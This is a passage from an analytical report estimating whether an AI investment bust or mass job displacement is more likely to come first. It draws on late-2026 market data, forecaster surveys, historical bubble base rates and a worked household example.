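| 4 December | S&P 500 falls 1.5% and Nvidia 7.8% after reports about OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's accounts |

The Nasdaq 100 fell below the bear-market line during trading on two days in November but closed above it both times. On 20 November it closed just above the line (Lange, 2026, *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*). On 25 November it fell by as much as 4.7% in the morning but ended the day only 0.6% lower (Bomey, 2026, *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*). The wider market also recovered that day, with the S&P 500 closing 0.3% lower after falling by as much as 3.2% (Associated Press figures in ABC News, 2026, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*).

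By these figures, the Nasdaq 100 closed on 25 November about 16.5% below its record, so the 19.5% fall that 24/7 Wall St. reported for that day was probably measured before the recovery.

The week to 27 November was Wall Street's best in more than a year, according to Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*. But Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was still heading for its worst November since 2008. The index had crossed the line 10% below its record on 20 November, when it dropped from roughly 7,176 to 6,910, so the record must have been between about 7,680 and 7,970. On 4 December it closed at 7,297, which was 5% to 8.5% below the record.

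Some AI companies lost far more than the indexes did in the year up to 20 November (Baker 2026, *The AI Bubble*).

| Company | Loss in 2026 to 20 November | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 32.7% | Rose 31% on 23 November, then fell 5.9%, 3.9% and, on 4 December, 7.8% |
| Oracle, a cloud company | 48.1% | Reached its lowest price in more than three years on 4 December |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | 44.8% | Fell about 12% on 24 November and again on 4 December |

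These percentages are falls since January. A fall from the peak is always at least as large, so Oracle and CoreWeave were more than 40% below their peaks on 20 November. Nvidia had lost over $2.5 trillion since October, according to Baker, and was worth about $3 trillion, a fall of roughly 45%. After Huang's return, its loss narrowed to a little over $2 trillion, or about 36%.

### Nvidia's troubles and doubts about AI profits

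Part of the fall had causes specific to Nvidia. Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, and after he was reinstated, senators questioned him about advanced chips that had ended up in China. On 4 December the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia was likely to miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report.

But investors were already selling AI shares before any of this. The Nasdaq 100 entered its correction ten days before Huang resigned. In MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026), Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers says that people had begun to question their assumptions about AI, chiefly that all the money going into it was well spent. Nvidia's losses fit this account. Bomey reports that by 25 November the company had lost more than $2 trillion since its October peak, nearly $1 trillion of it since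 the scandal broke. About half of the loss therefore came before the scandal.

The scandal probably did deepen the sell-off. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 was about 16.5% below its record and nearly 12% below its level when Huang resigned. It must therefore have recovered to within roughly 5% of the record by the time he left, so most of the gap on 25 November opened afterwards. Other bad news arrived in the same two weeks, including a threat by President Trump to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, and a poor second day for Anthropic's shares.

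According to Bloomberg figures in 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese news report, Nvidia accounted for about 23% of the Nasdaq 100's fall, and six chip companies, including Nvidia, for more than 60%. Even so, the two kinds of cause are hard to separate, because Nvidia also invests in other AI companies and guarantees some of their obligations. Investors were asking whether a new chief executive would continue this support. A scandal at Nvidia could therefore make it harder for its customers to pay for their data centres.

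The events of 4 December are easier to interpret. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, swung from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in Tokyo. AMD and Broadcom fell about as much as Nvidia. If investors had been worried only about Nvidia's accounts, its competitors should have fallen less, since they could hope to win its customers.

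OpenAI's stalled revenue is limited evidence about the whole industry, because its latest model had a muted reception and some of its customers may have gone to rivals.

### Have companies cut their spending plans?

The latest company forecasts include no general cut in capital spending. At the end of October, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Meta had just raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion.

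Forecasts for 2027 were rising as well. On 14 October, the research firm TrendForce estimated that nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, would spend $957 billion in 2026, just over twice the 2025 total, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce had raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%.

All of these figures predate the worst of the sell-off. Companies usually update their plans when they publish results, which most will next do in early 2027. A company that decided in late November to build less might not have announced it yet.

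The strain is easier to see in borrowing costs. In August, S&P Global Ratings predicted that six big builders would spend more cash than they generated in 2026 and 2027 and not recover until 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). In November, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had to offer an 8.3% yield on a $32 billion debt sale. Analyst Luke Lango saw this as a sign that money was running out for weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave. Oracle's bonds already have yields typical of junk bonds, the debt of companies that lenders consider risky.

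The nine companies' yearly spending would shrink in 2027 only if it came in at least 36% below TrendForce's forecast. Oracle and the smaller firms could not cause a shortfall that large by themselves, so at least some of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would have to build much less than they planned in October.

### A deflating bubble or a passing scare?

Baker, an economist who had long argued that AI was in a bubble, welcomes the fall because the boom was sending money to the wrong places. Baker thinks a crash now will do less damage than one a year later, and that prices have much further to fall. Hank Smith of Haverford Trust, quoted in NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026), is less gloomy but thinks AI shares could stay out of favour through 2027.

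Most of the Wall Street analysts Lichtenberg cites expected the drop to pass. Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank said that growth and earnings remained strong. Chris Larkin of E*Trade noted that only five of the 15 corrections since 1983 had become bear markets. An Allianz strategist in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) blamed changing sentiment about data-centre spending and interest rates, and saw no deterioration in companies' underlying business.

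The optimists are right that the economy as a whole is strong. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and consumer confidence in November was the highest since January 2025. But much of that growth came from business investment, and AI spending is a large part of business investment, so the growth is not evidence that the spending was wise.

Good earnings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Associated Press reports that companies are generally doing well, but its examples on 4 December were a beauty retailer and a grocer. The question for AI shares is whether AI itself will earn enough to repay the cost of the chips and data centres. OpenAI's flat revenue is direct evidence on that question, and it supports the pessimists. Technology shares can also fall after good results, as when Analog Devices, a chip-maker, beat expectations in November and lost more than 17%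 of its value in a day.

### Applying the thresholds

| Event | Had it happened by 5 December 2026? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early displacement | Probably, since 2024 or 2025 | Young workers in exposed jobs had fallen 19% behind their peers by June 2026, while total employment held up |
| Financial correction | Yes | Nasdaq 100 on 2 November, S&P 500 on 20 November |
| Bear market in the Nasdaq 100 | Only during trading | The index closed above the line on 20 and 25 November |
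| AI investment bust | No | Oracle and CoreWeave had fallen more than 40%, but spending was still growing |
| Financial crisis | No sign of one | Borrowing had become expensive for weaker AI companies, not for firms outside the boom |
| Mass displacement | No | 80.7% of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs, against a threshold of 78.9% |

The claim that early displacement came before the correction applies only to this sell-off. The Nasdaq 100 had already gone through two other corrections in 2026 and a bear market in April 2025, after Trump's tariffs. Corrections are so common that one will nearly always occur shortly before or after any change in the job market.

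The order also does not show that one event caused the other. Investors were selling because they doubted that AI would earn enough, whereas in Citrini's scenario they sell because laid-off workers have stopped spending. Doubt about AI's earnings is closer to the opposite worry, since a technology that was rapidly replacing office workers would have plenty of paying customers.

By November, the fall in share prices had not clearly caused any job losses either. In a University of Michigan survey, people with the largest shareholdings reported that their finances had worsened, but construction and manufacturing, the industries that depend most on data-centre building, both added workers. November's official job figures cover the middle of the month, before the S&P 500 entered its correction, so December's will be the first to cover the period after that.

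An AI investment bust could not have met its second condition in 2026, because spending that year was about double the 2025 total. The first full year in which spending could shrink is 2027.

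## How can the odds of each order be estimated?

Published forecasts usually cover a crash or job losses, but rarely which comes first. To estimate the order, a forecaster has to find a probability for each event, convert both into yearly risks, and then account for how one event affects the other.

### Forecasts of job losses

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 61.0% at the start of 2030.

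Respondents also made forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected labor force participation of 59.3% and unemployment of 6% in that scenario, compared with 5% unemployment in the forecast that assumed no scenario.

The threshold for mass displacement is a 2-point fall in the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54, so these figures must first be converted to employment rates. The share of adults in work is the participation rate multiplied by the share of participants who have jobs. It is 58.0% in the general forecast (61.0 × 0.95) and 55.7% with rapid progress (59.3 × 0.94), so about 4% fewer people would be working. If employment fell by the same proportion among people aged 25 to 54, their employment rate would drop by about 3 points, enough to count as mass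 displacement.

Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. They answered before most of 2026's progress in AI, so the figure would probably be higher now. The chance of mass displacement may be higher or lower than 14%, because rapid progress might eliminate fewer jobs than the median economist expected, and moderate progress might eliminate more. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges and found a one-in-ten chance that labor force participation would be below 56.9% in 2030 and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above 65.2%. The upper figure is far higher than today's rate, so much of the range reflects general uncertainty rather than fear of AI.

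Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* has more recent forecasts, which combine predictions from volunteers and professionals. On 5 December 2026, its median forecast for US employment, compared with 2025, was no change by 2027, a fall of 0.9% by 2030 and a fall of 2.2% by 2035. Two other versions of the 2030 forecast are conditional. The last column is estimated from the quartiles, assuming that probability is spread evenly between them.

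| Condition for 2030 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance of a fall of 2.5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.2% | −0.9% | +3.2% | 43% |
| Real GDP grows | −5.5% | −0.4% | +4.1% | 40% |
| AI benchmarks stagnate | −3.4% | +0.9% | +4.9% | 30% |

If the population aged 25 to 54 stays the same size, a 2.5% fall in employment lowers the group's employment rate by about 2 points. Under that assumption, forecasters see a 43% chance of a fall that large by 2030, or 30% if AI stopped improving. Continued AI progress therefore adds about 13 percentage points. This probably understates AI's role, because existing models could displace workers without further progress.

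About 40 people answered each version, so the medians are not very stable. The Metaculus page for general readers gives a forecast fall of 4% by 2035 instead of 2.2%. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported a forecast fall of about 3%, when official projections showed growth of about 3%.

Forecasters are more worried about young people. The median forecast for unemployment among new graduates in 2030 is 9.5%, up from 5.6% in early 2026. That would mean worse early displacement, but it would hardly affect the unemployment rate for people aged 25 to 54. One forecaster suggests larger losses might take time, noting that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve even though digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete.

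### Prediction markets on a crash

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that would pay $1 sells for 24 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 24%.

Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* market lets traders bet on an AI industry downturn by the end of 2026. A downturn counts if at least three events from a list happen within 90 days. One is Nvidia's shares closing 50% below their record, and another is a fund of chip-makers' shares closing 40% below its record. The market's price in May 2026 implies a chance of about 35% over a full year, if the level of risk stays the same.

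*AI bubble pops in 2026?*, a small market on the play-money site Manifold, used a milder definition and had a much higher probability, 45% in December 2025. It resolves to yes if seven big technology companies lose 20% of their value within three months, or if the Nasdaq 100 falls 15% in that time and major news outlets attribute the fall to an AI bubble bursting. The index had fallen more than 15% in late November 2026, seven weeks after its peak, so the result could depend on how journalists described the fall.

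In April 2026, traders on another Manifold question saw a 44% chance that AI would cause a visible break in the trend of US unemployment or GDP by 2028, according to the personal dashboard *AI Employment Futures*. A sudden rise in GDP growth would count even if nobody lost a job, so the 44% is not a forecast of job losses.

None of these markets asks whether spending on AI infrastructure will shrink, which is half of the definition of an AI investment bust.

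### How often steep rises end in a crash

Past booms provide a base rate for crashes, meaning how often they occurred in similar cases. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which a US industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and also beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. As a check, they repeated the analysis for industries in 31 other countries from the 1980s onwards.

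| Rise in the previous two years | US industries that crashed | Industries abroad that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% (21 of 40) | 50% (53 of 107) |
| At least 150% | 80% (12 of 15) | 67% (of 51) |

A steep rise makes a crash much more likely, but investors cannot tell from it when to sell. After a 100% rise, US industries returned 7% on average over the next year and 0% over two years. The industries that crashed first rose another 30% on average. The 19 industries that avoided a crash gained 46% in two years.

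The 40 cases also come from fewer than 40 separate booms, because four belong to the dot-com boom and four to the boom of the late 1920s.

Applying the table to AI requires knowing how much faster AI shares rose than the market. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026) cites the analyst Jim Bianco, who found that AI shares gained more than 500% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and their peak on 6 October 2026. At a steady pace, that is about 150% every two years. The S&P 500 nearly doubled over the same period, which is about 40% every two years. AI shares therefore beat the market by roughly 110 percentage points every two years, which puts them in the 100% row, where about half of industries crashed.

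Greenwood and colleagues start the two-year count when an industry first passes the threshold. If AI shares rose steadily, they passed it in late 2024, and the two years have just ended. Unless the group fell 40% during that time, it would count as a boom that did not crash. A second count could start now because returns over the past two years are still high, but the base rate is a weaker guide to a boom that has already lasted this long.

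A hazard rate expresses the same evidence as the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is *h*, the chance of the event within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*h* × *t*). A 53% chance in two years corresponds to a rate of about 0.37 a year, compared with 0.08 for an industry picked at random.

### What company spending implies

Technology companies' spending also implies a forecast. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (June 2026), Wachter and Wachter asked how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to break even. They studied Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together spent $155 billion in 2022 and are on course to spend $755 billion in 2026 and about $1,090 billion in 2027.

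Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year. If the $155 billion only replaced what wore out in 2022, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment before the boom. In the model, the best amount of equipment to own rises in proportion to its productivity, so the spending reveals the increase that managers expect:

productivity multiple = (spending in 2024–27 ÷ equipment before the boom + 1 − yearly wear) ÷ (1 + 3 × yearly wear)

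With $2,452 billion of spending, AI productivity must rise by a factor of (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75, or about 2.7, for the investment to break even. In Wachter and Wachter's slides, the required multiple is between 3.4 and 5 when most of the spending comes late in the period, as in the actual figures.

The model also allows for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a probability of 50%. This gives a 25% chance of no further jump, 50% of one and 25% of two, in which case AI adds about 5, 20 or 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030, respectively. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, not because they estimated the odds.

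The model is more useful for its implications for spending. In the version without construction delays, the companies invest $1,715 billion in 2028 to prepare for a possible jump, then $741 billion in 2029 if the jump does not come. If neither jump comes, yearly spending settles at about $441 billion, well under half the 2027 level. Spending could therefore collapse even if managers had been right about the first 2.7-fold increase.

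Managers could also be wrong about it. Wachter and Wachter say the consequences would be falling share prices, missed interest payments and perhaps bankruptcies. They point out that companies racing for the same customers may each invest as if they will win, and so invest too much overall. The required multiple ranges from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle. Oracle's shares have also been among the hardest hit, so investors may have reached a similar conclusion.

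The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey are less optimistic than the managers. Their median forecast for growth in 2025–29 is 2.5% a year, while other forecasters typically expect 2.0%. Over five years the difference adds about 2.5 points to GDP, half of what AI adds in Wachter and Wachter's lowest scenario. The comparison is loose, because the companies also earn money abroad. But if the economists are right, much of the spending will probably lose money and a bust is likely. A bust is less likely if the managers are right, though AI may then be capable enough to displace many workers.

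### Turning two risks into an order

Let *f* be the yearly hazard rate of an AI investment bust and *d* the yearly hazard rate of mass displacement. If both are constant, the chance that neither has happened after *H* years is e^(−(*f* + *d*) × *H*). When one of them does happen, the chance that it is the bust equals the bust's share of the total risk:

chance that the bust comes first within *H* years = *f* ÷ (*f* + *d*) × (1 − e^(−(*f* + *d*) × *H*))

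Swapping *f* and *d* in the first fraction gives the chance that displacement comes first. For illustration, if *f* = 0.20, *d* = 0.05 and *H* = 5, the chance that at least one event happens is 1 − e^(−1.25), or 71%. The bust's share of that chance is 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80%. There is therefore a 57% chance that the bust comes first, a 14% chance that displacement comes first, and a 29% chance that neither happens.

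A bust may raise or lower the later risk of displacement, depending on whether it speeds up automation or starves it of money. If *d*′ is the displacement rate after a bust, the chance that a bust comes first and displacement follows within the period is:

*P* − *f* × e^(−*d*′ × *H*) × (1 − e^(−(*f* + *d* − *d*′) × *H*)) ÷ (*f* + *d* − *d*′)

Here *P* is the 57% from the first formula. The part of the formula after *P* removes the cases in which a bust happens but displacement has not arrived by the end.

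| Effect of the bust on the displacement rate | Chance of a bust followed by displacement within five years |
|---|---|
| Halves it, to 0.025 | 4% |
| Leaves it at 0.05 | 8% |
| Doubles it, to 0.10 | 14% |

If neither event affects the other, the 14% for displacement also divides into two parts. In 6% of cases a bust follows, and in 8% it does not. The full picture for five years is then:

| Outcome | Chance |
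|---|---|
| Bust, then mass displacement | 8% |
| Bust only | 49% |
| Mass displacement, then bust | 6% |
| Mass displacement only | 8% |
| Neither | 29% |

The bust is four times as likely as mass displacement to be the first event, but if both happen, the two orders are almost equally likely. A forecaster who says the bust will come first is mostly predicting a bust without mass displacement before the period ends. Over ten years, the chance of a bust followed by displacement rises from 8% to 21%.

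### Where the simple model fails

Both risks depend on how capable AI becomes, so they are not independent. Suppose there is a 25% chance of fast progress, in which *f* is 0.08 and *d* is 0.14, and a 75% chance of slower progress, in which *f* is 0.24 and *d* is 0.02. The averages are still 0.20 for *f* and 0.05 for *d*.

| | Bust first | Displacement first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 24% | 42% | 33% |
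| Slower progress | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| Weighted average | 56% | 15% | 29% |

The average is almost the same as before, but it combines two very different forecasts. The chance that both events happen within five years falls from 14% to 9%, because the conditions that make one more likely reduce the chance of the other. This assumes that capable AI protects investors. If several companies have equally capable models and compete on price, fast progress could raise both risks.

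The odds also depend on the thresholds. If a 40% fall in share prices counted as a bust, whether or not spending shrank, the estimate of *f* from the base rate would be about 0.37. With *d* still at 0.05, the probability would be 77% that the bust comes first, 10% that displacement does, and 12% that neither happens.

Constant rates are also unrealistic. The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 would have to fall another 1.8 percentage points to reach the threshold. That is unlikely within a few months without a severe recession, but it becomes more plausible as AI improves and firms reorganise around it.

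### Starting from December 2026

The financial correction has already happened, so the useful question is whether it will turn into a bust. A correction alone is weak evidence of a coming bust, since most corrections do not become bear markets. But it does bring prices closer to the threshold for one. If that threshold is 40% below the peak, shares that are already down 20% need to fall another 25% to reach it.

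Based on past booms, AI shares have about an even chance of falling 40% from their peak by the end of 2028. For that to count as a bust, spending on AI would also have to shrink. Spending shrank after the railway and telecom booms, though not always immediately. The largest AI companies are richer than the telecom firms were, and some could keep building. If shares do fall that far, a two-in-three chance that spending shrinks seems reasonable, which makes the probability of a bust by the end of 2028 about 35%.

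Most of that risk falls in 2028, because spending forecasts for 2027 are so far above the 2026 level that the yearly total is unlikely to shrink in 2027. If companies cancel projects that year, the drop will mostly appear in the 2028 totals. If there is no bust by the end of 2028, the rate in the table drops to 0.15, about twice the rate for an ordinary industry.

The rates for displacement rise each year. They are set to imply a 12% chance of displacement by mid-2030, which matches the one-in-eight chance from the Metaculus forecasts.

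| Year | Bust rate | Displacement rate | Chance that neither has happened by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 2028 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 63% |
| 2029 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 41% |
| 2031 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 32% |

Applying the formula to each year gives a 55% chance that the bust comes first by the end of 2031, a 13% chance that displacement does, and a 32% chance of neither. If the bust does not change the later displacement rates, there is a 10% chance of a bust followed by displacement and a 3% chance of displacement followed by a bust. The 10% falls to 5% if the bust halves those rates and rises to 17% if it doubles them.

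The inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Rates used | Bust first | Displacement first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the yearly table | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Bust rates halved | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Displacement rates doubled | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Both changes | 31% | 30% | 39% |

Displacement becomes about as likely as a bust to come first only if both sets of rates are wrong by a factor of two in displacement's favour. That could happen, particularly if AI is now improving much faster than forecasters expected.

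### What would change the odds

Some developments would affect only one of the two risks. Others would move both.

| Development | Risk of a bust | Risk of mass displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta cuts its 2027 spending plan | Rises | Falls a little, after a delay |
| AI companies cannot sell new debt, even at high interest rates | Rises | Falls a little, after a delay |
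| OpenAI and its rivals report fast revenue growth again | Falls | Rises |
| A sudden improvement lets AI do whole office jobs cheaply | Probably falls | Rises |
| AI prices collapse because rival models are equally good | Rises | Rises |
| Governments limit data-centre building | Rises | Falls |
| Employment falls among experienced workers in exposed jobs, while profits grow | Falls at first | Rises |
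| Employment falls mainly in construction and other jobs with little exposure | Rises | Little change |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that AI shares fell in early November after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. Such limits would reduce spending directly and keep AI more expensive by making computing scarcer.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that a boom was more likely to end in a crash when share prices had become more volatile, their rise had sped up, companies had issued more shares, and newer firms had done better than older ones. AI companies have been issuing shares, and Global Market News' *Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains. Anthropic Plunges 10%. Is the AI Trade Over?* (2026) describes Anthropic's November listing as the largest in history. Sales growth did not help Greenwood and colleagues predict which American booms would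 crash, so better revenue figures from OpenAI should reassure investors only a little.

Wang and Chen recommend checking each part of the AI industry separately, because chip-makers with large profits and start-ups with thin ones may not fail together. They would worry most about a segment where prices keep rising further above an estimate of what future profits are worth, investors are unusually enthusiastic, and customers still don't pay enough to cover the cost of equipment before it wears out.

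Chen distinguishes three ways workers can lose income to AI: layoffs, pay cuts and hiring freezes. Layoffs appear in unemployment claims, and pay cuts appear in wage data. A hiring freeze probably comes first, but it is the hardest to see because the missing jobs were never advertised. Low unemployment claims are therefore poor evidence that displacement has not begun. A drop in job adverts could have causes other than AI, so it is stronger evidence of displacement if it occurs mainly in occupations exposed to AI.

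A piece of news should move the odds of a bust according to how much more often it appears before a bust than at other times. Suppose a big cloud company cuts its spending plan in early 2027, and such cuts are three times as likely when a bust is coming as when one isn't. If the estimated chance of a bust was 35%, the odds were 35 to 65. Multiplying by three gives odds of 105 to 65, or a probability of 62%. A weak monthly jobs report is about as common whether or not a bust is coming, so it should hardly change the estimate.

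## How does the order change what households and governments can absorb?

Resilience here means the ability to keep incomes, credit and public services going through a shock. Households rely on their savings, banks on their capital and governments on their ability to borrow. These take time to rebuild, so the order matters most when the second shock follows soon after the first.

### What losing a job costs

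*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records to follow American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005. The men were 50 or younger and had spent at least three years with an employer that then shrank by 30% or more. The paper compared their pay with that of similar men who kept their jobs and added up the gap over 20 years, discounting later years at 5%.

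| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss, in years of former pay | Loss, as a share of 20 years' expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

Workers displaced when unemployment is below 6% lose 1.4 years of pay (the first two rows combined), half the 2.8 years lost when it is above 8%. The loss rises unevenly with unemployment and is almost the same at 5% and 7%. After a bust as mild as the dot-com crash, when unemployment peaked at 6.3%, a displaced worker would lose about 50% more than one displaced at today's 4.0%. Only a severe recession would make the loss more than two and a half times as large as at 4.0%.

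Most of the extra earnings loss from being displaced in a recession comes at the start. Men displaced in recessions earned 39% less than expected in the first year, compared with 25% for those displaced in expansions. Both groups then recovered at about the same pace, so the men displaced in recessions were still 15% to 20% behind after ten years or more. One likely reason, proposed in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, is that employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards in a slump, so displaced workers have to accept lower-grade jobs and work their way up again.

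The pattern also holds for women and younger men. Women who lost jobs in expansions lost 1.3 years of pay, and those who lost jobs in recessions lost 3.3. For men in their twenties, the losses were 1.7 and 4.0 years. But unemployment explains only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in these losses. Some of the extra loss in deep recessions may also come from the kind of job that disappears, since the early 1980s were bad for American heavy industry as well as for the job market.

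Two things weaken the case that workers are better off if displacement comes first. Davis and von Wachter report that displaced workers earn significantly more if they quickly find a stable job in their old industry. AI could make such jobs hard to find even in a boom, so the loss of 1.06 years of pay in the table may be too low for an accountant whose whole occupation is shrinking. Mass displacement would also raise unemployment by itself, so only the first people displaced would look for work in a strong job market. If 2.6 million people aged 25 to 54 lost their jobs and kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.0% to about 5.5%, and the expected loss would rise from 1.06 to 1.56 years of pay.

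### Who takes the loss in a bust

A bust does more damage when people have borrowed to buy the assets that fall. In *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2016) found that financial crises are more common after housing bubbles than after share bubbles alone. They also measured the output lost in recessions since 1870. In an ordinary recession, output per person fell by about 1% in the first year and was about 7% above its starting point after five. After a share bubble, it fell by about 2% in the first year and was 4% above its starting point after five. After a housing bubble with fast credit growth, it was still below its starting point after five years.

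One explanation for why falls in share prices and house prices have different effects is who owns the asset and how they paid for it. Most people borrow to buy a house, but few borrow to buy shares. When house prices fall, some owners sell or cut their spending to reduce their debts, which pushes prices and demand down further.

Lenders add to the damage when they respond to losses by cutting credit. Suppose a bank has $100 million of its own capital behind $1 billion of loans, a ratio of 10%, and loses $20 million on a failed data centre. With $80 million of capital left and $980 million of loans, it has to cut its loans to $800 million to get back to 10% without raising new capital. That removes $180 million of credit, mostly from borrowers who had nothing to do with data centres. If shareholders had paid for the building, the $20 million loss would not have forced the bank to cut lending.

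Jordà and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between share bubbles with fast credit growth and those with slow credit growth. Because the AI boom is mainly in shares, this is good evidence that falling AI shares alone would do limited harm, but it is poor evidence about the debt behind the data centres. Their credit figures measure bank lending, while AI companies have borrowed largely through bonds and private funds. Their sample also contains no boom in which technology companies raised this much debt outside the banks.

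The order affects how much capital lenders have when many borrowers lose their jobs. If job losses come first, banks still have their capital and can afford to let people postpone payments. If the financial correction comes first, banks have already written off AI loans and have more reason to refuse. Interest rates matter in either order. Mortgage rates tend to follow ten-year government yields, which were 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua, so homeowners with cheaper mortgages from earlier years cannot lower their payments by refinancing.

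### One family in both orders

Suppose a worker earns $100,000 a year and the family needs $5,000 a month to live on. The family has $20,000 in savings, a pension account with $200,000 in shares, and a $400,000 house with a $300,000 mortgage. Unemployment benefit is $2,000 a month for six months. In the bust, shares fall 35% and house prices 10%. All these figures are assumptions.

If displacement comes first, the worker finds another job after six months. The family is short $3,000 a month, or $18,000 in total, and covers it from savings. The bust later cuts the pension from $200,000 to $130,000, but the family doesn't have to sell, so the account returns to $200,000 if shares recover.

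If the bust comes first, the pension falls while the worker is still employed. The layoff follows in a bad job market, and finding new work takes a year. The family falls $18,000 short in the first six months and $30,000 short in the next six, after unemployment benefits end. Savings cover $20,000 of this. To cover the other $28,000, the family must withdraw $40,000 from the pension if tax and penalties take 30%. The remaining $90,000 grows to only $138,000 when shares recover.

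The pension is $62,000 smaller. About $40,000 of that comes from the longer search, because the family would have had to withdraw that amount even at peak prices. The other $22,000 comes from selling at low prices. The difference in future pay is larger than either. By Davis and von Wachter's figures, the worker can expect to lose about $106,000 if displaced now and $282,000 if displaced when unemployment has reached 8%.

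| | Displacement first | Displacement first, then the new job is lost in the bust | Bust first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months without work | 6 | 6, then 12 | 12 |
| Savings left | $2,000 | None | None |
| Pension once shares recover | $200,000 | $99,000 | $138,000 |

The middle column is the worst for the family's pension. The first job search uses up most of the family's savings, and the family then loses the replacement job in the bust. This risk is real because, as Davis and von Wachter report, displaced workers have less stable jobs for up to ten years. Losing a job in good times rather than in a bust therefore helps a family only if the next job lasts.

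Equity in the house falls from $100,000 to $60,000 in the bust, and banks prefer to lend against a house when the owner has a salary, so a family that wanted to borrow would need to arrange the loan before the layoff. A pension outside the stock market may not be safe either. Baker warns that some insurers selling annuities (contracts that pay a regular income) have invested heavily in AI companies' shares and debt. A family with no savings or shares would lose nothing directly in the crash, but whether the crash or the layoff came first, it would be unable to pay its bills in the first month without work.

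### How much room the government has

The US government would enter either shock already borrowing heavily. The federal deficit was $1.9 trillion, or 6.2% of GDP, in the fiscal year to September 2026 (Pringle, 2026, *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*), compared with an average of 3.8% over the past 50 years. The deficit has been this large in only eight other years since 1946, all of them after the financial crisis of 2008 or the start of the pandemic. Interest cost $1.14 trillion, or 21% of the government's $5.4 trillion of revenue.

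Debt held by the public is larger than the economy (Rainey, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, projects that the debt will reach 120% of GDP by 2036. This figure is from *CBO Releases February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), a summary by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits.

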